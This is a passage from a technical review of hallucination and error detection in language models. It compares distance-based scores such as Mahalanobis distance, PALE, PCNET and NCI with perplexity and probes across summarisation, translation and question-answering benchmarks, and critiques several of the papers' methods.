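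A method that is better at recognising unfamiliar text isn't necessarily better at predicting output quality. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to separate embeddings of BBC summaries from embeddings of the background outputs. It was better than relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) at recognising CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.989 against 0.958. But its pooled correlation with quality was lower, at 0.213 against 0.385. The classifier gave similar scores to slightly unfamiliar news and very unfamiliar chats, while RMD gave the news intermediate scores, roughly in line with its output quality.

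For translation, distance predicted output quality less well than perplexity did. On held-out sentences from the training collection, the input's relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) had a correlation of 0.147 with BLEURT, a measure of translation quality, compared with 0.309 for perplexity. With all the sources pooled, the correlation for RMD rose to 0.195, still below the 0.286 for perplexity. Within the Koran and software texts, the correlation for RMD was slightly negative.

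### When filtering by distance helps

Darrin and colleagues measured how translation quality changes when a filter removes texts that look unfamiliar. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. They set each filter to keep about 80% of familiar texts, then tested it on texts with a different topic and on texts in a different language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish.

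| Average BLEU | New topic | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar texts, no filter | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| Unfamiliar texts, no filter | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| All texts, no filter | 46.2 | 50.1 |
| All texts, Mahalanobis filter | 45.4 | 55.3 |
| All texts, likelihood filter | 50.9 | 59.7 |

The Mahalanobis filter removed about 60% of the unfamiliar texts, whether they were in a new language or on a new topic. With the new language, this raised average quality by five points because the model translated that language very badly. With the new topic, the model translated nearly as well as it did on the familiar texts, so the filter removed mostly good translations and average quality fell slightly. Across both kinds of change, the correlation between Mahalanobis distance and BLEU was only −0.05 within the familiar texts, −0.05 within the unfamiliar ones and −0.09 overall, whereas a useful score would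 have a strongly negative correlation.

The likelihood filter removed texts whose translations had a low average log-probability per token. It was worse than Mahalanobis distance at detecting OOD inputs from both a new topic (AUROC 0.73) and a new language (0.78), but it improved the translations more. However, Darrin and colleagues also gave the model some extra fine-tuning for this baseline.

### Combining distance with perplexity

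The results for summaries suggest that perplexity and output RMD complement each other. As texts became less familiar, from BBC articles to chats, the correlation of perplexity with quality fell from 0.256 to 0.068, while that of output RMD rose from 0.053 to 0.314.

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and distance in two ways. The simpler one puts both scores on the same scale by converting each to a percentile rank, the percentage of texts that score no higher, and then adds the two ranks. An answer at the 95th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for distance gets 115, so it counts as less risky than one at the 65th percentile for both, which gets 130. The other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity and both RMD scores. It was trained on a random tenth of the data, with an automatic measure of quality as its target.

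For summaries from all sources, the sum of ranks had a correlation of 0.415 with human ratings and the regression 0.422, compared with 0.385 for output RMD and 0.300 for perplexity. For summaries of BBC articles alone, however, the sum of ranks had a correlation of 0.250, no better than perplexity. For translations, adding the rank of input RMD to that of perplexity raised the correlation from 0.286 to 0.361, slightly above the 0.336 of COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations.

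The invented example helps explain the gain if we add a second signal that is unrelated to the domain and tells wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75. Distance alone has an AUROC of 0.74 on the pooled answers. If we rank all unfamiliar answers as riskier than all familiar ones, and use the second signal to order the answers within each domain, the AUROC rises to 0.84. This is because distance captures the difference in risk between the domains, while the second signal captures differences among answers in the same domain.

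In selective generation too, removing outputs by the combined scores left the best average quality at almost every removal rate, for both summaries and translations. For translations, perplexity alone did better than distance alone until about 65% of the outputs had been removed, after which distance did better.

Much of the benefit came from dropping whole sources. Filtering by the combined score removed summaries of chats and Reddit stories first, and removed almost no summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until 30% of all summaries were gone. Among translations, it removed the Koran, subtitles and Reddit comments early and kept legal text until near the end. A service with a narrow, steady stream of inputs would have fewer sources to drop, so it could expect a smaller benefit.

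The gain may also shrink when the other signal is stronger than perplexity. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from a model's output into one strong baseline, then added the model's hidden states. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Their method doesn't measure density, but their results show that hidden states can add little to a good detector even when they detect errors well by themselves.

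### Comparing attention with that of normal translations

Distance can predict poor output within a single domain if it measures something closely tied to the error. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) looked for translations that have little or nothing to do with the source text. One German sentence in their data describes settling into a room, opening the windows and enjoying the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

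Their detector uses attention instead of hidden states. A translation model assigns attention weights to the tokens of the source sentence for each word it writes, and these weights add up to 1. Averaging them over the whole translation shows how much each source token contributed. In hallucinated translations, most of the weight is often on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare such patterns by optimal transport, which treats each pattern as a pile of material and finds the cheapest way to reshape one pile into another. The cost is called the Wasserstein distance. In their simplest score, the target is perfectly even attention and every move costs the same. For a sentence of five tokens, even attention gives each token 0.2. If the full stop gets 0.8 and the other four tokens get 0.05 each, the distance is

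½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + 4 × |0.05 − 0.2|) = 0.6

so 60% of the attention would have to move.

A second score compares a translation's attention pattern with real examples instead of with evenly spread attention. Guerreiro and colleagues collected the attention patterns of 250,000 translations that an automatic measure had rated highly. The detector measures the distance between a new translation's pattern and up to 1,000 of these, chosen from translations of similar length. Unlike in the first score, the distance increases with how far attention has to be moved along the sentence. The score is the average of the four smallest distances, which makes it a nearest-neighbour method. The researchers' combined detector uses the first score when it is extremely high and the second otherwise.

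The test set for the detectors was 3,415 German–English translations with human labels. Of these, 294 were hallucinations: 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly detached, and 86 wrongly repeated words or phrases. The table gives the AUROC for each kind.

| Score | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
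| Distance from good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Distance from even attention | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |

The combined detector's advantage over log-probability came almost entirely from repetitive translations. When set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, it also flagged 48% of the translations that were not hallucinations, compared with 59% for log-probability. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation, did better than both. It had an AUROC of 0.917 and flagged 27% of the translations that were not hallucinations.

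These translations came from the same collection as the model's training data, so a difference between domains cannot explain the result. But the target was narrow, because another 1,073 translations that were incorrect but not detached from the source counted as non-hallucinations. A translation with one wrong date belongs in that group. Using translations of any quality as the reference lowered the AUROC of the second score only from 0.842 to 0.833. Guerreiro and colleagues take this as evidence that hallucinations differ from most other translations the model produces, including incorrect ones.

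The detector also missed some severe failures. When the model copied the German sentence instead of translating it, attention still moved through the source in the normal order. The method also needs a model with a separate encoder, which rules out most current chatbots.

### Learning how to pool the tokens

Averaging hidden states over tokens can discard the pattern that makes a text unusual. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with texts of two tokens. The two hidden states lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

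AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For hidden states z₁ to z_T and a learned vector w, the weight of token t is

a_t = exp(β z_tᵀw) / [exp(β z₁ᵀw) + … + exp(β z_Tᵀw)]

where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the direction of w. With β = 1 and w = (1, 1), the familiar text puts 98% of its weight on the token at (1, 1), and its weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). The unfamiliar text weights its tokens equally, so its average stays at (0, 0). The method then measures how far the weighted average of a new text lies from that of the reference data along w, squares the difference, and adds up the results for many learned vectors. It can learn these vectors from familiar texts alone. If β is zero, every token gets the same weight, and with as many vectors as dimensions the score can reproduce ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

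Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with a threshold that let 95% of BBC articles pass. Using hidden states from the input, Mahalanobis distance also let through 39.7% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 4.7% for AP-OOD. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for Mahalanobis distance. The improvement was much smaller in translation, where AP-OOD let through 70.4% of unfamiliar texts and perplexity, the best alternative, let through 77.1%. Legal text remained difficult, with AP-OOD's AUROC at 0.63 for inputs and 0.57 for outputs. RMD, which was compared separately because it needs background data, scored about 0.30 on legal text, similar to what Ren and colleagues had found.

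All these figures measure OOD detection. Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether AP-OOD gives higher scores to summaries or translations with factual errors, and they describe hallucination detection as a related but separate field. The logistic regression classifier's results showed that a better OOD detector can be worse at predicting output quality, so AP-OOD's improvement may not carry over to hallucination detection.

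There is less evidence on models built like today's chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small model of this type, on five kinds of text, including clinical notes and company reports. The average AUROC was 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.776 for perplexity and 0.867 for AP-OOD. Darrin and colleagues tested whether Mahalanobis distance could recognise German input to BLOOMZ, a multilingual model not specifically trained on German, and the method scored 0.66. Hofmann and colleagues expect a further difficulty with larger models, whose training has so many stages that it is unclear which texts should count as unfamiliar.

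## Does it help to measure distance from correct answers instead?

Distance from correct answers predicts errors better than distance from a domain does, but it requires labelled answers and works best alongside the model's own token probabilities. The main evidence comes from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who fitted the reference distribution to answers that the model had got right. Other researchers also model wrong answers. Some of their detectors score very high, but they work more like classifiers trained on right and wrong answers than like measures of how unusual an answer is.

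### Building a reference from correct answers

The reference consists of hidden states from those of the model's own answers that pass a quality check. If Q(y) is the grade of an answer y and τ is the threshold for passing, the reference for layer l is

E_l = { h_l(t) : t is a token in an answer y with Q(y) > τ }

Vazhentsev and colleagues used eleven datasets. On the five with short or easily checked answers, they kept only answers that exactly matched the reference. On the other six, which require summaries or longer explanations, they kept answers that scored above 0.3 on AlignScore, a separate model that measures how well a text agrees factually with a reference. Some of these "correct" answers may therefore be only partly right.

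The next step is to fit a mean and a covariance matrix at each layer. A new answer with T tokens then gets one score per layer, the average Mahalanobis distance (MD) of its tokens:

D_l(y) = [MD_l(t₁) + MD_l(t₂) + … + MD_l(t_T)] / T

The relative version first subtracts each token's distance to a background Gaussian. That Gaussian describes all the tokens the model generated for prompts from a background dataset, whatever their quality.

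Averaging distances keeps information that averaging vectors discards. If h̄ is the average of an answer's hidden states, and the mean and covariance are held fixed, then

average of MD(hᵢ) = MD(h̄) + average of (hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hᵢ − h̄)

The first term is the distance of the averaged vector. The second measures how widely the tokens spread around their average, which is lost when a detector averages the vectors. In the two-token example from Hofmann and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar texts had the same average. The tokens of a familiar text lie near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those of an unfamiliar text lie near (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Under a Gaussian with mean (0, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, each token scores about 1.1 in a familiar text and about 10 in an unfamiliar one, so averaging the distances easily separates the two kinds of text.

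### From many layers to one score

A Llama model with eight billion parameters has 32 layers, so each answer gets 32 scores. Vazhentsev and colleagues turn these into a single number in five steps:

1. Split the graded answers into two parts.
2. Fit the Gaussians to the correct answers in the first part.
3. Compute the layer scores of every answer in the second part, right or wrong, and compress them to ten numbers with PCA.
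4. Fit a linear regression that predicts low quality from those ten numbers.
5. Refit the Gaussians on the correct answers from both parts, keeping the regression.

The split matters because a Gaussian tends to lie closer to the points used to fit it than to new ones, so a regression trained on those same points would learn from distances that are too small. The compression is there because the scores of different layers can be strongly correlated, which makes regression weights unreliable.

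The regression's weights are unconstrained, and some may be negative. A larger distance from correct answers at one layer could therefore lower the predicted risk.

The researchers also add the sequence probability in two ways. The simpler one gives it to the regression as an eleventh input. The other is a hybrid that ranks answers. If the regression rates an answer as low-risk, the hybrid ranks it only by its sequence probability. Otherwise, it takes a weighted sum of the answer's regression and probability ranks. The researchers use the second part of the graded answers to tune the thresholds and the weight. The hybrid is based on the idea that distance is most informative for atypical answers, while probability can still separate good from bad among typical ones.

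### What the labels contribute

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They first compared the distances layer by layer, without the regression. Whole-answer distances, computed from averaged vectors, had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) near or below zero on most datasets, so rejecting answers by distance was no better than rejecting them at random. This was true of plain MD, relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and robust density estimation. These scores were useful only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and even there they did not beat sequence probability.

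Token distances did better on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat summaries, where all the methods performed about equally. The best results usually came from middle layers.

The researchers also fitted the token distances to all of the model's training answers, right and wrong, which measures how unusual an answer is for the model without using labels. Using only the correct answers consistently gave better results. The largest gains, 0.2 to 0.3 in PRR, came on medical questions from MedQUAD and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions. These gains are comparable to sequence probability's entire PRR on the two datasets (0.356 and 0.277 for Llama). On MedQUAD, however, a threshold of 0.3 did clearly better than 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8, so the gain there may partly depend on a favourable choice of threshold.

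Filtering may work partly by selecting easy questions. If a model answers most questions about capital cities correctly and most questions about minor football matches wrongly, its correct answers will mostly be about capitals. Distance from those correct answers can give a good PRR just by flagging football answers, which is the pooling effect on a smaller scale. Testing each dataset separately, as Vazhentsev and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because one dataset can mix easy and hard topics.

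### How well the full method works

The table gives the PRR for Llama on each dataset, with quality measured by AlignScore or, for the last two rows, accuracy. "Distances" is the regression on relative token distances. The probe is SAPLMA, which uses the hidden states of a middle layer.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Probe | Distances | Distances and probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
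| XSum (news summaries) | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| SamSum (chat summaries) | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.297 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.211 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
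| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |
| Average | 0.301 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

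Distances alone beat sequence probability on six of the eleven datasets and lost on the other five, by a wide margin on trivia. Combining the two gave a much larger improvement, which suggests that they catch different errors. The clearest case is MMLU, where the PRR was 0.405 for probability, 0.504 for distances and 0.816 for the two combined.

The pattern was similar for Gemma. The average PRR was 0.289 for sequence probability, 0.373 for distances and 0.473 for the two combined. The probe averaged 0.368, nearly the same as distances. A developer who already has labels therefore gains little from measuring distance instead of training a probe, at least on this model and these tasks. On TruthfulQA, the probe's PRR was 0.460, well above the combined regression's 0.368.

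The method is fast once fitted. It added 5.3% to the running time as a hybrid and 7.6% as a regression with sequence probability. Detectors that sample five extra answers added between 315% and 700%, while the probe added 0.04%. These figures exclude the time spent collecting and grading the training answers. The researchers used 2,000 to 5,000 of these answers for most datasets, although 200 to 500 gave only slightly worse results on all datasets except SamSum and MedQUAD.

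### Unseen tasks and single claims

Correct answers to one kind of question may be a poor reference for another kind. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on 400 examples from each dataset except one, then scoring answers from the dataset they left out. The table compares the Llama results with those of the same methods trained on the target dataset.

| PRR | SamSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
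|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Distances and probability, same dataset | 0.408 | 0.575 | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 |
| Distances and probability, unseen dataset | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |
| Hybrid, same dataset | 0.297 | 0.506 | 0.308 | 0.653 | 0.609 |
| Hybrid, unseen dataset | 0.229 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.644 | 0.770 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.313 | 0.490 | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.481 |
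| Probe, unseen dataset | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.009 | 0.091 | −0.097 |

The paper's abstract describes the generalisation as strong, but its results section reports a significant decline for supervised methods. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the regression scored below sequence probability, which needs no training. The hybrid did better, but on the first three datasets its PRR was within 0.011 of sequence probability's, so it probably relied almost entirely on probability there. On MMLU it did much better than sequence probability, even though the training data contained no multiple-choice questions.

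The probe lost nearly all its value on unseen datasets. The regression and the hybrid had access to sequence probability and the probe did not, so this doesn't establish that distances carry over to new tasks better than raw hidden states do. Results for distances alone on unseen datasets would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give any.

In a separate experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues scored individual claims within long answers by Mistral 7B. The regression on distances had an AUROC of 0.647, little better than the 0.638 from asking the model whether each claim was true. The best baseline, a more elaborate score based on the model's output probabilities, reached 0.716. Combining that score with distances gave 0.750. The probe scored 0.489, about the same as guessing.

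### Modelling wrong answers too

When the reference is made of correct answers, wrong answers are identified only so they can be left out. The regression is trained on both, but the Gaussians are still fitted only to the correct ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, instead propose PALE, which fits one Gaussian to true answers and another to false ones.

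PALE avoids human labelling by having a strong language model, in most experiments Claude, write both kinds of answer. One prompt asks for a truthful answer to each training question and another asks for a hallucinated one. A further prompt selects the best candidates. The developer then runs these texts through the model whose answers need checking and collects the hidden states. To classify a new answer, PALE compares its distances to the two Gaussians. Written so that a high value means high risk, the score is

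R(h) = MD_true(h) − MD_false(h)

The paper interprets a high score as evidence of hallucination, but its formula has the opposite sign. Anyone implementing the method would need to reverse either the formula's sign or the interpretation.

The formula is the same as for RMD, with false answers in place of the background data. This matters because false answers are examples of what the detector should predict, whereas background data is just general text. On TruthfulQA, using both Gaussians gave an AUROC 11.7% higher on average than using only true answers, and 39.0% higher than using only false ones.

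The table shows AUROCs for a Llama 3.1 model. Each row gives the dataset whose questions supplied the artificial answers, and each column gives the dataset used for testing. The Llama model itself generated the test answers, which count as true if they score high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer.

| Trained on | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
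| TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.470 | 0.812 |
| TriviaQA | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.552 | 0.810 |
| CoQA | 0.674 | 0.733 | 0.579 | 0.823 |
| TyDi QA | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.512 | 0.853 |

PALE transfers well to three of the four datasets, where its performance drops by at most 0.09 when the training questions come from another dataset. This suggests that part of the difference between true and false answers is shared across topics. The small drop could also reflect the style of text a language model produces when asked to invent something false, but then the score should help less with answers Llama gives without that instruction.

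On CoQA, where questions refer to a passage and an earlier conversation, PALE did only about as well as guessing with Llama, even when trained on the same dataset. Perplexity scored 0.698, and agreement between sampled answers scored 0.744. PALE did much better on CoQA with OPT (0.786) and Qwen 2.5 (0.790), so the weakness may be specific to Llama's hidden states.

### When two distances make a classifier

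As with RMD, the squared terms cancel if the two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix. The difference between the distances is then a linear classifier:

R(h) = 2(μ_false − μ_true)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + μ_trueᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_true − μ_falseᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_false

The first term is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and the other two are constants. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. It also gives a probability. If P(true) and P(false) are the overall shares of true and false answers, Bayes' rule gives

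log [P(false | h) / P(true | h)] = ½ R(h) + log [P(false) / P(true)]

Logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict the labels instead of calculating them from two means and a covariance matrix. Calculating the weights takes fewer examples if the Gaussian assumption is right, but logistic regression is usually safer if it is wrong.

The link holds for any two densities, not just Gaussians. The odds that an answer is false equal the density of false answers at that point divided by the density of correct answers, multiplied by the overall odds that an answer is false. A model of both densities therefore gives a classifier, and a classifier that outputs accurate probabilities gives the ratio of the densities. But the classifier doesn't give either density separately, and a user needs a density to judge whether an answer is unusual.

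Suppose true answers have mean (0, 0), false answers have mean (1, −1), and both groups have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The score then simplifies to 10(x − y − 1).

| Point | Distance from true answers | Distance from false answers | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| (1, −1) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (10, 10) | 111 | 121 | −10 |
| (−5, 5) | 250 | 360 | −110 |

The point (10, 10) is very far from both groups but gets the same score as the average true answer. The point (−5, 5) is even further from the true answers but gets the lowest risk score of all. The score depends only on position along one direction, so it can't be used to detect that an answer is unlike anything in the reference data. A detector based only on distance from the true answers would have flagged both points.

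With different covariance matrices, the squared terms don't cancel, and the detector tends to assign a distant point to whichever group is more spread out. In one dimension, suppose both groups have a mean of 0, and the true answers have a variance of 1 and the false ones a variance of 4. Then R(h) = h² − h²/4, or 0.75h², and risk rises with distance from the mean. If the variances are swapped, the score becomes −0.75h², and the most unusual answers get the lowest risk scores. The hypothesis that atypical answers are more often wrong therefore holds in such a detector only if false answers vary more than true ones.

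PALE uses separate covariance matrices, so it isn't exactly linear. But it measures distance only along the five directions in which each group varies most, so an answer could be highly unusual in the several thousand other dimensions without affecting its score.

These properties don't make the score worse at finding errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that, on all four datasets, PALE beat a classifier trained directly on the same artificial answers, which they attribute to the classifier overfitting. Modelling each group with a few parameters can therefore be a good way to learn from limited data. PALE's success is evidence that right and wrong answers differ in a learnable way, but it isn't evidence that wrong answers lie far from the model's training data.

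### Moving the hidden states apart

Another approach is to change the hidden states so that true and false answers separate more clearly. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, do this with a learned vector v. After the model finishes an answer, they run the text through it again and add 5v to every token's hidden state at one of the earlier layers, which also changes the hidden states at later layers. The detector takes the last token's hidden state at the final layer and rescales it to length 1, giving r.

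Two more vectors, called prototypes, represent true and false answers. The probability that an answer is true depends on which prototype r points towards:

P(true) = exp(10 μ_trueᵀ r) / [exp(10 μ_trueᵀ r) + exp(10 μ_falseᵀ r)]

The corresponding log-odds are 10(μ_true − μ_false)ᵀ r, a weighted sum of the entries of r, so this detector's last step is also a linear classifier. The formula comes from treating the two groups as equally concentrated clusters on a sphere, the spherical counterpart of two Gaussians with equal covariance.

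Training uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other dataset. Park and colleagues adjust the steering vector v so that the labelled answers move towards the prototype that matches their label. They then assign provisional labels to unlabelled answers, keep the 128 answers with the most confident labels and train again. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe in the last row was trained on the full labelled training set, without the steering vector.

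| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, no steering vector | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.508 |
| Prototypes with steering vector | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| The same, plus unlabelled answers | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Probe with all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |

The first row seems to show that true and false answers overlap almost completely before steering. Park and colleagues read it this way, and a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states in their paper also shows heavy overlap. If the answers do overlap this much, the final layer offers little support for the density hypothesis, and the separation comes from training.

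However, undertrained prototypes could also explain the near-chance results. The prototypes start as random vectors, and each update gives 99% of the weight to the old prototype and 1% to the average of the labelled answers. The first training phase has 20 updates. If the test without steering used the same settings, its prototypes moved only about a fifth of the way from their random starting points to those averages. A detector with largely random prototypes would score near 0.5 even if the two groups were well separated. The fully trained probe did far better with unaltered hidden states, so those states do contain usable information about correctness.

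The detector also transferred to new questions. After training on TruthfulQA, it had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 when trained on TriviaQA itself. The results depended more on how the researchers defined a correct answer. When they used GPT-4o to judge the answers instead of an automatic similarity measure, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751. With the original labels and the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.766.

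Park and colleagues also reprint earlier results for Llama 2, some of which nearly match the scores PALE's paper lists for Llama 3.1. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, scored 62.17% with Llama 2 and is listed at 62.16% for Llama 3.1. For another method, EigenScore, the figures are 51.93% and 51.92%. Different models are unlikely to score so similarly, so some of the Llama baselines PALE is compared with may actually be Llama 2 results.

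### A density trained to separate right from wrong

The highest scores come from *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, which reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 for a detector called PCNET. A small neural network compresses the last token's final hidden state into a vector z of 128 numbers, and a probabilistic circuit assigns z a density C(z). The circuit builds a complicated density out of simple ones, using products to combine dimensions and weighted sums to combine clusters, so it can describe shapes that a single Gaussian can't. It needs only one pass to compute the score.

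The compressing network and the circuit learn together from 250 true and 250 false examples. Writing z⁺ for a true example and z⁻ for a false one, training minimises

0.8 × average of [−log C(z⁺)] + 0.2 × average of max(0, 5 + log C(z⁻) − log C(z⁺))

The first part rewards high density at true examples, as in ordinary density estimation. The second penalises a pair unless the true example's log-density is at least 5 higher than the false one's, which means its density is at least e⁵, or about 148, times as high. If the true example's log-density is −10 and the false one's is −12, the gap is 2 and the penalty is 3. This penalty directly trains the detector to rank false examples as riskier than true ones, which is what AUROC measures.

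The compressing network can increase C(z⁺) by squeezing true examples into a small region, wherever they lay before compression, so even the first part doesn't measure the density of the original hidden states.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with one to eight billion parameters. HaloScope is an earlier detector that searches unlabelled answers for a pattern associated with hallucination.

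| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCNET | 0.95–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.66–0.81 |
| HaloScope | 0.63–0.97 | 0.82–0.97 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Token probability | 0.55–0.56 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.47–0.53 |

### Where the false examples come from

PCNET's near-perfect scores may reflect easy examples. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* does not explain how it obtained its false answers, but those in the TriviaQA examples it prints look like answers taken from other questions. The false answer is "PARIS" for a question about Henry VIII's second wife, "Jonathan Swift" for one about what a person with thalassophobia fears, and "ROBERT SCHUMANN" for one about the county that contains the hill Brown Willy. Each is the wrong type of answer for its question, so a detector could reject it without knowing any of the facts.

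Another sign of this is that one baseline had almost identical AUROCs for all four models: about 0.56 on CoQA, 0.58 on SQuAD, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on TruthfulQA. This baseline judges whether the text of an answer follows from the supplied passage, so its AUROCs should have varied if each model had been scored on its own answers. The most likely explanation is that all four models processed the same stored answers.

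TruthfulQA is the exception because it comes with false answers written for each question, many of them popular misconceptions. These answers are plausible and of the right kind, much like the hallucinations that mislead users. PCNET's AUROC on TruthfulQA was between 0.66 and 0.81, the best of the methods compared but far from perfect. This is probably a better guide to its performance on real errors, though the false answers used here may also be stored ones that the models didn't produce.

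The paper reports no test in which PCNET learned from one dataset and scored answers from another, so the results don't show whether PCNET learned a general difference between true and false answers or separate patterns for each dataset. On CoQA, it came close to its best performance with only 100 training examples, which would also be consistent with PCNET detecting a simple mismatch between questions and answers.

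Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) faced a similar difficulty in *Hallucination Detection* when they tried to label answers without grading them. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Only Llama 2's training data ended before those events, so they labelled all of its answers as hallucinated and all of Llama 3's as correct. They extracted keywords from each answer and used BERT to turn them into vectors.

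Their detector measures the distances from a new answer to all the training answers in each group, hallucinated and correct. It then checks whether these distances look more like those among the hallucinated answers or those among the correct ones. Its best accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The distances among the hallucinated answers also had a longer upper tail, which would support the idea that false answers vary more. But every false answer came from one model and every true answer from another, so both findings could reflect differences in how the two models write. The test and training answers were also to the same 64 questions, so it is unclear whether the detector would work on a new question.

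## Can distance be estimated without access to any training data?

Researchers have developed detectors that need no training data, but these don't measure distance from it. Some use the model's weights to measure how much more probability it assigns to one token than to the alternatives. Others measure how well several answers to the same prompt agree. Both kinds can catch errors, but a false answer can pass either test.

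The pretraining corpus can rarely serve as the reference for measuring distance, because it is usually private, too large to process and hard to sample without bias. The reference can instead be fitted to correct answers, but this requires graded answers. Counting how often a fact appears in the corpus works only for the few models whose developers published the corpus.

### Reading geometry from the weights

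Liu and colleagues start from the model's last step. The final matrix holds a weight vector w_v for each token v, and Liu and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 3B as 128,256 tokens. For a final hidden state z, each token gets a number called a logit,

w_vᵀz + b_v

where b_v is a constant called the bias. Because an image classifier scores its categories in the same way, a detector designed for classifiers can score every token as the model writes it.

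The weights are a product of training, so they may carry some information about the training data. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, base this idea on a pattern that appears in classifiers trained until they make no errors on their training data. The vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and the direction from the overall mean to that point matches the direction of the class's weight vector. The trend begins long before training errors disappear. After 50 passes through the training data, a detector based on it distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for the highest class probability.

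Language models can't follow this pattern exactly. Many different tokens can follow the same words, so the training error never reaches zero. Full collapse also places all classes, which here are tokens, at equal angles to each other. That takes almost as many dimensions as classes, but Llama 3.2 3B has only about 3,000 dimensions for its 128,256 tokens. Any benefit for language models must therefore come from a weaker version of the pattern.

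The score based on this idea is called NCI, for "neural collapse inspired":

NCI(z) = w_ĉᵀ(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Here ĉ is the most likely token and μ is the mean hidden state over the training data. A high score means that z − μ points in roughly the same direction as the weight vector of ĉ. The original score for image classifiers also included a term for the length of the vector, which the language model version omits.

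### A substitute for the training mean

The formula still needs μ. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the model has the least preference among tokens, because the geometry of well-trained classifiers suggests that the mean lies near there. They define this point as the one where the logits vary least across the vocabulary:

μ* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀPb

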